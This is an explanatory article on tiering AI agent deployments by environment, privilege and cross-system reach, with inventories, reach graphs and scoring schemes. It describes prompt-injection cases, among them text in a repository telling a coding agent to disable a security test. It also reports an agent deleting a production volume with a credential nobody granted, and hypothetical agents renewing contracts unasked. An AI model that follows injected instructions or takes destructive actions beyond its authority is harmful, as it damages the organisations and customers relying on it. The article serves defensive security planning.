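# Risk Tiers for AI Deployments by Environment, Privilege and Reach

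## What is classified, and the three settings

A risk tier is a level that sets the minimum controls for an AI system. Organisations assign tiers so that a system that moves money is not treated the same as a summarising tool on a test machine. The tier depends mainly on where the system runs, what it may do there, and how many other systems it can affect. Tiers matter most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. An agent can delete a file or pay the wrong supplier by mistake, while a chatbot can only give a wrong answer that somebody may or may not act on. Schemes differ on whether a higher number means more or less risk, so "lowest", "middle" and "highest" are clearer names than numbers.

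### The parts of a deployment

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude files the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. When the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, Claude may notice that it does not have the cap amount and ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, the task expands to include reading a shared drive, a step nobody specified in advance.

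The harness is the software around the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines it as the layer that connects the model service to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. Anthropic uses the word in two ways. Its account of trustworthy agents defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and treats tools as a separate component. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026), published a week earlier, includes the loop, tools, guardrails and context management in the harness. The difference does not affect tiering as long as someone counts every part. Treating the harness as a security boundary is risky, however, because, as OpenAI points out, a harness does not isolate anything by itself. Isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

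Tools are the services and applications through which the model acts, such as email, a database or a command line. One tool can include very different permissions. For example, a connector to a ticket system may let the model search tickets, change them, send messages outside the company and administer the whole service, and OpenAI treats these as different risks. Permissions can also change after a tool is approved, since a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next update.

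Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to another system who is making a request. A valid credential does not determine what its holder ought to do. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise that this is a new commitment and ask first. Conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process invoices, and pay.

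The runtime is the running software that carries out the agent's work on a laptop, on a server or in a container (a packaged environment that shares a machine with others). Its surroundings determine which files, network addresses and stored secrets the agent can reach, including those that nobody meant to make available.

Tiers apply to deployments, where a deployment is the model together with its tools, credentials, data, runtime and permitted task. The model alone is not enough to judge possible harm. Anthropic observes that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges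 directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Privileges do affect risk, but this is a little too strong, because wide privileges over a sealed laboratory full of invented data endanger very little. Since risk depends on the deployment, approving a model once does not approve its later uses. OpenAI advises security teams to review a deployment again when it gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. A more capable model can also raise the tier of a deployment that has otherwise stayed the same.

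### Environment, privilege and reach

Environment is where a deployment runs and which data and systems surround it. Privilege is what it may do there. Privileged access, at the upper end, is permission to change security settings, identities, infrastructure, money or critical records. Cross-system reach is the ability to affect several separately administered systems, directly or through a chain of credentials and tools.

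These attributes are easy to confuse because they often rise together. In an invented example that shows how they differ, a software team has an agent that tidies up storage volumes, the virtual disks a company rents from a cloud host.

- The agent can delete volumes in one project. In a practice project full of dummy data, a wrong deletion costs somebody an afternoon. In the project that holds customer orders, the same permission over the same number of projects can take the business offline. Only the environment differs.
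- The agent works in the live project and nowhere else. In one configuration it lists unused volumes for a person to remove; in another it removes them. Only the privilege differs.
- The agent deletes volumes in live projects. One credential covers a single project, while another covers every project of every team on the account. Only the reach differs.

The last of these contrasts exists in commercial products. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, issues access tokens that differ in scope. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, lists them from broadest to narrowest in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An account token gives access to everything in every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment within it.

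Reach can also exceed what any credential grants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the organisation added without a thorough review. Because the organisation has separated its agents poorly, the attacker can move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An inventory that listed only the support agent's permissions would not have shown this path. The three attributes together shape the blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The organisation needs to record each attribute separately first, whether its scheme then adds them into a score or uses the worst one to set the tier.

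### Three settings

Software teams already keep environments separate, for reasons that predate agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) require organisations to segregate development, testing, staging and production, chiefly to keep faulty or malicious content out of the live system. ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, also has a control for this, which DQS's *Developing and releasing secure software with ISO 27001 controls A.8.28–A.8.31* covers. An earlier wording of the US government's control catalogue, reproduced in Tenable's *Separate Test Environments*, defines separation to mean that activity in the test environment must not affect operations, and operational information must not enter the test environment by accident. This practice classifies environments by the stage the software has reached. It remains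 the foundation for agents too, but the stage is only a label, and an agent in "development" may hold credentials for a live system.

The settings below therefore go by what a deployment can touch.

1. Isolated non-production: the deployment has no live data, no live credentials and no route to systems that people rely on. All of these conditions must hold.
2. Shared service: the deployment works on a platform, data store or tool that several teams, customers or agents use, so that one user's fault can affect the others.
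3. Privileged or cross-system production: the deployment works on live systems or records on which the organisation's operations or customers depend, and it has privileged access, cross-system reach or both.

This three-way division helps organise and compare many existing schemes. It is not a standard, and no official standard appears to draw exactly these lines.

The definitions also leave out some agents, such as one that corrects spelling on a single live product page. It is in production but has neither privileged access nor cross-system reach. It fits best in the middle setting, shared, because every customer who reads the page depends on the agent's edits. It helps to test for isolation first, then for privilege and reach in production, and to treat whatever remains as shared. That order also prevents an agent with administrator rights over a company's login service from being classified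 as an ordinary user of a shared platform.

A staging system, a rehearsal copy of production, is non-production in name, but it fails the first condition of isolation if it holds a copy of live data. An agent that corrupts the copied data may hurt nobody outside the team, but one that leaks it hurts the same customers as a leak from production would. The Australian Signals Directorate forbids production data in a non-production environment unless that environment is at least as secure as production. The current US catalogue, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, ties protection to the impact level of the data and also requires the organisation to approve, document and control the use of live data. A staging system with live data therefore belongs at least in the middle setting, with production-grade limits on who can read the data and where it can go, even if the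 limits on changing it are looser. Invented data would restore isolation, but some tests need real data. The IRS, the US federal tax authority, gives the example of income modelling that has to match the entire population of state and federal returns. It also warns that test environments often have weaker security than production systems, which makes the copied data an attractive target.

A test agent with a live credential is a clearer case. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production storage volume belonging to PocketOS, a customer of Railway. According to PocketOS's founder, whose account appears in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the volume on its own initiative. Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a long-lived Railway token with account scope, the widest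 available, on the user's machine. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API the agent called deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

Both accounts come from parties with something to defend, and the founder is the only source for the staging detail. But both parties agree that the agent used an available credential to delete live data, which is what matters for classification. If the runtime can read a credential and the network lets the agent use it, the deployment has whatever access that credential confers, even if nobody gave it to the agent. Here the credential allowed the agent to destroy live infrastructure, so the deployment belongs in the highest setting, whatever the team called the environment.

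A read-only agent in production cannot cause some harms, such as overwriting a record, but its reads can do damage that no backup repairs. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person approves each reply before it is sent, but approval does not undo the sensitive read, and the information may still leave by another permitted path. A read-only agent on one live system therefore starts in the middle setting. It moves higher if it can read working passwords or tokens for privileged actions and has some way to use them, because a read can then lead to a destructive action, as it did in the PocketOS deletion.

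### The invoice agent in three versions

A hypothetical invoice agent, similar to the one in OpenAI's guide, shows how widely a single product can vary across these settings, even when every version uses the same model.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sealed test network with invented invoices | Live document store and ticket system that several teams use | Live finance systems |
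| Privilege | Reads test files | Reads documents and tickets | Edits supplier records and releases payments |
| Cross-system reach | None | Reads two systems, changes neither | Can change supplier records and move money through a separate payment system |
| Setting | Isolated non-production | Shared service | Privileged and cross-system production |

If Version 1 misreads a total or puts the date in the wrong field, the team learns from the mistake. Version 1 stays in the isolated setting only while the conditions hold. A developer who copies in twenty real invoices to make the test more realistic has changed the setting, even if the agent's code is the same.

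Version 2 cannot change records, but it reads text that other people wrote. Suppliers write the invoices and colleagues write the tickets, so either can carry a prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. The agent might answer one team's question with another team's confidential contract, or send the document store so many requests that the store slows down for everyone. It counts as having no cross-system reach only while nothing it reads lets it affect either system. A ticket containing an administrator's password could give it that ability.

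Version 3 can change the bank account on a supplier's record and then release a payment to that supplier. Each step is ordinary accounts work, but together they can send the company's money to a thief, which is why OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as individually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar failure in a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity.

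The agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out version 3. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in wider use, would let routine invoices through and require independent approval for any new commitment.

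## Tracing what a deployment can reach

The three versions of the invoice agent were easy to place because the example listed everything each one could touch. For a real deployment, somebody has to compile that list. The settings page shows the tools an administrator connected, but not any passwords stored in files on the same machine or what those passwords open. An organisation that assigns a tier from the settings page alone can easily set it too low.

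### The inventory entry

OpenAI advises security teams to keep an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each one's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Its questions for assessing a deployment add the external destinations the agent can reach and the low-trust inputs that can influence its plan. Version 2 of the invoice agent answers colleagues' questions from a live document store and a ticket system. A first entry for it might look like this:

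| Item | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of accounts payable; answers staff questions about invoices |
| Identity and credentials | Its own service account, with one key for the document store and one for the ticket system |
| Tools and actions | Search and read documents; search and read tickets |
| Data | Invoices, supplier contracts, ticket text |
| Network destinations | Document store, ticket system, model provider |
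| Untrusted inputs | Supplier invoices, tickets written by colleagues |

Most of these lines are harder to fill in correctly than they look.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that an agent gets its authority either from a user who delegates their own permissions or from the organisation, which issues permissions to the agent's own identity. With delegation, the agent's reach depends on who is using it, so the entry should describe the most privileged person allowed to use it. An agent with its own identity, like version 2, has the same reach whoever asks, so a colleague who isn't allowed to open a contract can ask the agent to fetch it. This is one form of the confused deputy problem.

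A credential often allows much more than its job requires. In an example from the same paper, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. If the user signs in with an older type of access token that covers repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work on every repository open to that user, and 16 of them can make changes. An entry that reads "GitHub access" leaves out these details. PocketOS, whose production data a coding agent deleted in April 2026, had a similar problem. According to its founder, as reported in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage volumes. The entry should therefore record everything the issuing service lets a credential do, whatever it was created for.

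An agent's tools can also permit more than its purpose requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions cover both. Authority to approve also belongs in this line. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

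The data a deployment can reach can include backups. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Railway, the host PocketOS used, kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so one deletion removed both. A team that counts on backups to limit the harm needs to check that the agent cannot reach them.

For network destinations, the entry should list the addresses the network allows the runtime to contact, which may be many more than its tools normally use. Untrusted inputs need their own line because an outsider can influence the agent through them without having any access. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. OpenAI recommends following the path from such an input to the most serious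 effect it could have, then identifying the independent control that would limit that effect.

### Ambient authority

An agent can have access that no settings page lists, because nobody granted it for the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and operating-system privileges that an agent inherits from its environment. Goel distinguishes this from the simpler mistake of giving an agent too many tools. An agent may need a command line for its job, but every command it runs can also use any keys the machine holds. In one of his examples, an agent runs in a container that has credentials for Amazon's cloud and uses them to open cloud storage while processing untrusted code.

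An agent can also have ambient authority indirectly, through another system. Software teams use automated pipelines to test and release code, and these often run with production credentials and the right to deploy. If an agent in a sealed container is allowed to start such a pipeline and edit the scripts it runs, the agent has much of the pipeline's power. Goel calls this privilege amplification. An inventory entry that lists "can trigger tests" would be accurate but would omit this power.

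In a small experiment, Goel also gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it through each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with one. In the ambient authority scenario, secrets were stored in environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts. The agent leaked them in all ten runs without the defence and in none of the ten after Goel removed them from the environment. Ten runs with one model on an artificial task are little evidence of how often this happens in practice, as Goel acknowledges. Zero leaks in ten runs is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in four, but the statistics matter less than usual here because an agent cannot leak secrets that have been removed from its environment.

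Checking version 2 means logging in to the server where the agent runs and looking at what the agent can reach. That server might also run a nightly export for the finance team, with the export's key stored in a file the agent's process can read. If so, the key belongs in the agent's entry, even though it was there before the agent and has nothing to do with invoices.

### Surface, blast radius and completed effect

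OpenAI proposes three measures for summarising what an agent could do:

- The reachable surface covers all the data, systems, actions and destinations open to the agent.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the organisation enforces its security controls.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

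An agent that summarises customer cases, and whose replies a person must approve, has a broad reachable surface that includes both sensitive records and outgoing messages. It can read the records on its own but needs approval to send a message. If it can also fetch web pages, it could disclose a customer's details by putting them into the address it requests, and the approver would never see this. For this reason, OpenAI recommends limiting both the data the agent can read and the ways information can leave.

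The blast radius can also be larger than the maximum completed effect. A hurried approver may pass a reply that contains another customer's address. The blast radius includes that harm because it happened despite the control, but the maximum completed effect leaves it out because it stops at the approver's decision. Recording both measures shows how much of the deployment's safety depends on people paying attention.

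OpenAI presents the three factors as a quick way to compare deployments alongside ordinary threat modelling. It gives no units for any of them, so a numeric score needs further rules.

### The reach graph

An organisation can identify the systems in the reachable surface almost mechanically by drawing a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). Here, each node is a system or a credential, and an edge from one node to another means that the first gives access to the second.

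1. Start at the agent's runtime. Draw an edge to every credential and system it can use directly, including the ambient ones.
2. For each credential, draw an edge to every system that accepts it.
3. For each system the agent can read, draw an edge to every credential that someone has left in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new nodes appear.

The deployment's transitive reach is every node that some chain of edges connects to the runtime.

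Suppose that an engineer once reported a failed payment through the ticket system used by version 2, and pasted a token for the payment system into the ticket to help whoever picked it up. Nobody removed it. The graph for version 2 then has these edges:

| Edge | In the inventory? | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime → document-store key → document store | Yes | The key works and allows reading |
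| Runtime → ticket-system key → ticket system | Yes | The key works and allows reading |
| Ticket system → payment token | No | The agent's search covers the old ticket |
| Payment token → payment system | No | The token still works, the network allows the connection, and the agent has a tool that can make the request |

The inventory lists two business systems that the agent can read. The graph contains a third, where the agent can move money. If all the conditions in the table hold, version 2 has privileged access in production and belongs in the highest setting with version 3, even though its own tools are still read-only.

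The last edge deserves the most attention because it requires three things at once. If the network blocks every destination outside the inventory, the agent cannot use the token itself, and version 2 stays in the middle setting. The agent may still repeat the token in an answer to a colleague whose laptop can connect to the payment system. Harm is then less likely because it depends on what the colleague does, but the organisation should still revoke the token.

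Support tickets can contain access tokens. Cloudflare (2025), which sells internet security services, described how an attacker used a chatbot's stolen credential to enter its support system that August and copy the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but it found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity linked to any. The attacker was human, not an AI agent, and the incident supports only the edge from tickets to tokens. Still, a ticket system should count as holding credentials until someone has searched it.

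Counting permissions can't replace drawing the graph. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on trimming agents' tool privileges, notes that two arrangements with the same number of privileges can differ greatly in security, because an attacker will pick the most advantageous way in. Version 2, for example, had the same two read permissions before and after the token appeared in the ticket.

"Blast radius" can mean different things in different tools and papers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that define it as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph. This definition is much closer to OpenAI's "reachable surface" than to its "effective blast radius", because it doesn't account for approvals or how severe the harm would be.

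### Capabilities in combination

The graph shows where an agent can go, but risk also depends on what the agent can do with several kinds of access combined. OpenAI gives two combinations to look for. An agent that has access to sensitive data and can send information externally could disclose that data. An agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls, because it can write and run its own program instead of using the company's limited email tool.

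Suppose the accounts team asks for version 2 to email suppliers to confirm that their invoices have arrived. Sending these emails carries little risk by itself, but the agent can also read every supplier's contract, and the new tool would give it a way to send those contracts outside the company. The reviewer who approves "send confirmation emails" therefore needs to know what else the agent can read and do.

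Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, against letting a single agent combine sensitive data, external communication and untrusted content. Version 2 with email would combine all three, since a supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice. OpenAI's pair, the first two of these, is the more cautious test for an inventory, because an agent with only those two can still send the wrong attachment by mistake. Untrusted content adds the risk that an outsider triggers the disclosure on purpose.

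Reviewing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. The 40 GitHub tools in the earlier example make 780 pairs, and longer chains add more. Reviewers can more easily label each tool by its effect (reads sensitive data, takes in untrusted text, sends data outside, changes records, runs code) and look for dangerous combinations of labels.

Splitting the capabilities between two agents helps only if the agents are really separate. Parisel draws a second kind of graph, with agents as nodes, in which one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads. If two agents can message each other directly, he assumes influence in both directions, since even the result of a delegated task can carry hidden instructions. If version 2 only reads contracts and another agent only sends mail, a contract can still leave the company when the mailing agent reads version 2's answers,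 and reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this.

In a large organisation this rule would produce a great many links, so Parisel keeps only those above a threshold that the organisation chooses. He bases the cut-off on how far apart two actions lie in the company's structure:

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Here $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole company, 1 for a department), and $F$ rises from 1 to 2 with sensitivity. Two ordinary resources in different departments are 0.5 apart, while two directly under the same department are 0.125 apart. Parisel calls this distance a blast radius as well, but it measures span, not severity. Reading a database and deleting it are zero apart because both actions concern the same resource. The distance can help reviewers find links between departments, but it would be a poor guide to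 which agent to worry about first.

### Gaps in the trace, and how to test it

Even a careful graph can miss reach that exists or show reach that does not. It can show false reach because each edge stands for a possible step, and a condition for that step may not hold. Parisel makes this point about his own graph and contrasts it with attack graphs, an older network security technique that gives each step explicit preconditions. The last column of the table for version 2 is based on that idea.

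Missing nodes are the more dangerous error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some agents create sub-agents, that agents and tools may load new software packages while running, and that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors. They recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not in it. Refusing access matters most, because a forgotten agent then stops working and its owner complains. Where a provider runs part of the system, the organisation may be unable to see inside that part, and OpenAI advises asking what evidence the provider can supply.

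The graph also shows only what the deployment could reach when the graph was drawn. People paste new tokens into tickets, and updates add new actions to tools, so changes call for another review. An agent that can grant permissions is harder to assess, because it can add edges to the graph itself. Parisel cites a finding by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, from long before AI agents, that it is generally difficult to decide whether somebody could eventually acquire a given right, unless the system restricts how rights can change. The practical answer is to assume that an agent which can grant access already has everything it could grant.

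The best way to test the trace is to try the edges, first without the model. An engineer can run an ordinary script from the agent's runtime that lists the credentials it can read, attempts connections to destinations that should be closed, and makes a harmless request with each credential outside its stated purpose. PocketOS could have tried its domain token on a request to list storage volumes. If the request had succeeded, it would have shown that the token's scope was wider than the company thought. Reading the service's permission rules or using a disposable copy is safer than trying destructive actions on live systems.

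A second test includes the agent. For version 2, the team could plant a ticket containing an invented token that works only on a decoy payment service, along with an instruction to use it. The team would then ask the agent a question that leads it to the ticket. OpenAI recommends testing with harmful instructions inside otherwise useful content and advises testers to follow the path to the affected system. The records should show whether a control blocked the agent's attempt or the agent never made one.

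The path may still be open even if the agent never tries the token. In one of Goel's other scenarios, the agent had a command line it did not need and used it in four of ten runs. At that rate, a team that ran three tests would never see the agent use it about one time in five, even though the command line was available in every run.

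## Turning a deployment's attributes into a tier

Once an organisation has traced what a deployment can reach, it needs a rule for turning the findings into a tier. With a weighted score, it rates each attribute, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. With a highest-attribute rule, the worst rating alone determines the tier. A score with hard gates is also a sum of ratings, but a few attributes each force a minimum tier, whatever the total.

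The choice of method matters most when a deployment is high-risk on one attribute and low-risk on the others. Suppose an agent can release payments but works in one system, keeps no memory and handles no personal data. A weighted score lets the three low-risk attributes pull the total down, which a highest-attribute rule or a hard gate on payments would prevent.

### What to rate

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published one of the fuller lists of attributes. It launched the first version on 22 January 2026, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and sorts the attributes accordingly:

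| Affects impact | Affects likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the use case can tolerate | How much the agent decides for itself |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Scope of actions, such as reading or writing | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
| Whether actions are reversible | Complexity of the system, such as several interacting agents |

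External systems appear on both sides because an agent may send data to them and take in untrusted text from them.

IMDA attaches no weights, scores or tiers to these factors, so two organisations could use the same list and reach different results. It does include a case study from Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses its own agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent resolves them with the user's confirmation. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments, security changes and permission changes.

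Dayos tiers individual actions, while the tiers in the earlier sections apply to whole deployments. The two approaches are compatible only if the agent has no credentials for the actions it must not take. Dayos's categories can also overlap. It puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, but granting access often means changing a permission.

### Letting the worst attribute decide

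The older model for this rule is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. Under this standard, a federal agency rates the impact of a system losing confidentiality, integrity (the accuracy of its data) or availability, each as low, moderate or high. The highest rating, which NIST calls the high-water mark, becomes the rating of the whole system. Knox Systems, a vendor, cites NIST's example of investigative information held by law enforcement, which rates high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. A system with that information is therefore rated high.

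The rule also applies across different kinds of data. Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003) described a system where a breach of some data would have a low impact and a breach of other data a high one. The whole system gets the high rating. That rating serves as a tier, since NIST (2004) calls it the starting point for selecting security controls.

A high-water mark is coarse because it gives a system with one high rating the same tier as a system with three. *RA-2 Security Categorization* reproduces an entry from NIST's control catalogue that offers a partial remedy, an extra step in which organisations prioritise their systems further "to obtain additional granularity".

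FIPS 199 is also limited for agents because it rates information and systems but not what a particular user may do with them. An agent that reads supplier records and one that rewrites them could work on the same system with the same rating.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply the highest-attribute rule to agents directly. They rate twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. These three concern how far the agent's actions can spread and who can stop them:

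| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Autonomy | A person must be involved in every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents |

The other dimensions include reversibility, data sensitivity, memory and the routes by which data can leave. An agent goes in the highest tier if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if it is at the top level of a separate five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only watch. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

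Liu and colleagues also average the twelve ratings, which they say helps separate the lowest tier from the middle one. In practice, the average never affects the result. An agent qualifies for the lowest tier only if every dimension is rated 1, and a single 2 puts it in the middle tier.

They justify the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. This is convincing when the properties are unrelated. Keeping no memory between sessions, for example, does not make a wire transfer easier to reverse. In one of their examples, a decision-support system goes into the highest tier because it handles regulated data, a risk that its average of only 1.42 would have hidden.

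The drawback is that many deployments end up in the highest tier. Of the seven example agents that Liu and colleagues rate, four are in the highest tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. A knowledge assistant that only retrieves documents is placed above the lowest tier because it remembers the current session and may see internal documents. Adding dimensions makes this worse, since a new dimension can raise a tier but never lower it. If each of twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of rating 3, about 72% of agents would be in the highest tier. Real attributes tend to rise together, so the true share would be lower, but it would still grow as dimensions were added. When most agents are in one tier, the tier no longer helps anyone decide which to review first.

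ARC also has no dimension for environment. Nobody watches version 1 of the invoice agent while it runs on its sealed test network, so its autonomy is 3 on ARC's scale, which puts it in the highest tier. Liu and colleagues suggest controls for that tier that include third-party validation and regulatory reporting, which are heavy requirements for an agent that can't harm anyone.

Stanford University avoids this problem by writing the environment into its criteria. Under Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, an agentic system is high risk if it meets any one of these conditions:

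- It handles or executes tool calls that affect administrative data, high-risk data or health information.
- It can operate with some autonomy across enterprise systems of record (the official sources for data such as payroll) without human oversight.
- It can take actions that are irreversible or hard to reverse.

Autonomy counts only when it extends across important systems, so version 1 stays in the lowest tier. Version 3 meets all three conditions if its supplier records are administrative data.

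Version 2 fits two of Stanford's tiers, because each tier's list begins with "any of the following". It only reads, which is a criterion for low risk, but it also uses internal business data, which is a criterion for moderate risk. The wording leaves unclear which tier applies. The sensible reading is that the highest matching tier does, and an organisation that borrows the scheme should write that down.

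Stanford adds a second label for where the agent acts and who receives its output: one person, an internal workflow or people outside the university. The main risk differs between these groups. Stanford lists it as data leaving the institution for an individual's assistant, and as privileged action at scale for an internal workflow agent. The label helps a reviewer decide what to look for, which a tier alone cannot do.

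### What a weighted score hides

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) presents a weighted score built from records of more than 1,200 AI incidents. It scores 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection or leaks of personal data, so the result describes a weakness in a given context rather than a whole deployment. Each input runs from 0 to 1. Likelihood and impact together have a weight of 0.35. The sensitivity of the context, the level of regulation and the risk left after safeguards have 0.15 each, and technical exposure and environment have 0.10 each. A total of 0.50 counts as moderate, 0.70 as high and 0.85 as critical.

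With these weights, the environment barely affects the score. The default environment rating is 0.60 for a research model in a sandbox and 0.85 for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare. The environment's weight is 0.10, so that difference of 0.25 adds 0.025 to the total, while the moderate band is 0.20 wide. Moving a system from a sandbox to a hospital would rarely change its tier if only the environment rating changed.

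The other ratings would change too. With every rating at its default for each system, prompt injection scores about 0.68 in the sandbox and 0.88 in healthcare, so it goes from moderate to critical. The score distinguishes the two settings only because several ratings rise together. If only the environment changed, as when the volume-deleting agent moves from a practice project to a live one, the score would stay almost the same.

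Adding ratings together can also give a positive score to a harm that has no chance of happening. Muhammad and colleagues give "feedback loop abuse" a likelihood of 0, but it still scores 0.438 because the context ratings are counted anyway. With their default values, no vulnerability can fall into the lowest band, which ends at 0.30.

### Scoring the invoice agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, avoid part of this problem by multiplying before they add. Their score is for agents in financial institutions:

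$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

Impact, $I$, rates the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause, from 1 to 10. A deployment that only looks up information scores 1, one that advises a person who makes consequential decisions scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10.

$A$ is the deployment's autonomy, scored from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, the action goes ahead after a delay unless somebody intervenes. At 3, a person reviews the logs daily. At 4, a person sees only exceptions. At 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

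$T$ is tool risk. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an external service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. The total is capped at 20.

The largest possible score is 38. An agent with 28.5 or more goes into the highest tier, one with at least 15.2 into the middle tier, and the rest into the lowest. With illustrative ratings, the invoice agent scores as follows:

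| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reads invented invoices | Answers questions from live documents and tickets | Edits supplier records and releases payments |
| Impact $I$ | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Autonomy $A$ | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Tool risk $T$ | 4 (eight internal read tools) | 10 (twenty internal read tools) | 12 (one irreversible tool, two reversible, four internal read tools) |
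| Calculation | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 | 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 | 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 12 |
| Score $R$ | 4.6 | 11.2 | 24 |
| Tier | Lowest | Lowest | Middle |

The multiplication works well for version 1, which has full autonomy but an impact of 1, so the autonomy adds little risk. ARC gives the same agent the highest tier.

The result for version 2 is harder to defend. Version 2 shares the lowest tier with the sealed test, although it reads confidential contracts and text written by outsiders. Narayanan and Nagaraj require prompt injection tests in the highest tier, but in the lowest they require only checks on the distribution of the agent's outputs. Version 2 would therefore go live without being tested for prompt injection, the attack it is most exposed to.

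Version 3 is in the middle tier, but an impact rating of 10 would raise its score to 28.8 and put it in the highest tier. An assessor could reasonably choose 10, since the agent has direct write access to a payment system and most payments go out unconfirmed. Another could choose 8, which keeps it in the middle tier, because the company is paying suppliers and not trading securities.

Autonomy has an even stronger effect. If a person approves every action, $A$ is 1 and the largest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is in the lowest tier whatever the agent can do. Version 3 with full approval scores 9.6, which is less than version 2. Even daily log reviews limit the score to 26, which keeps an agent that trades securities all day out of the highest tier.

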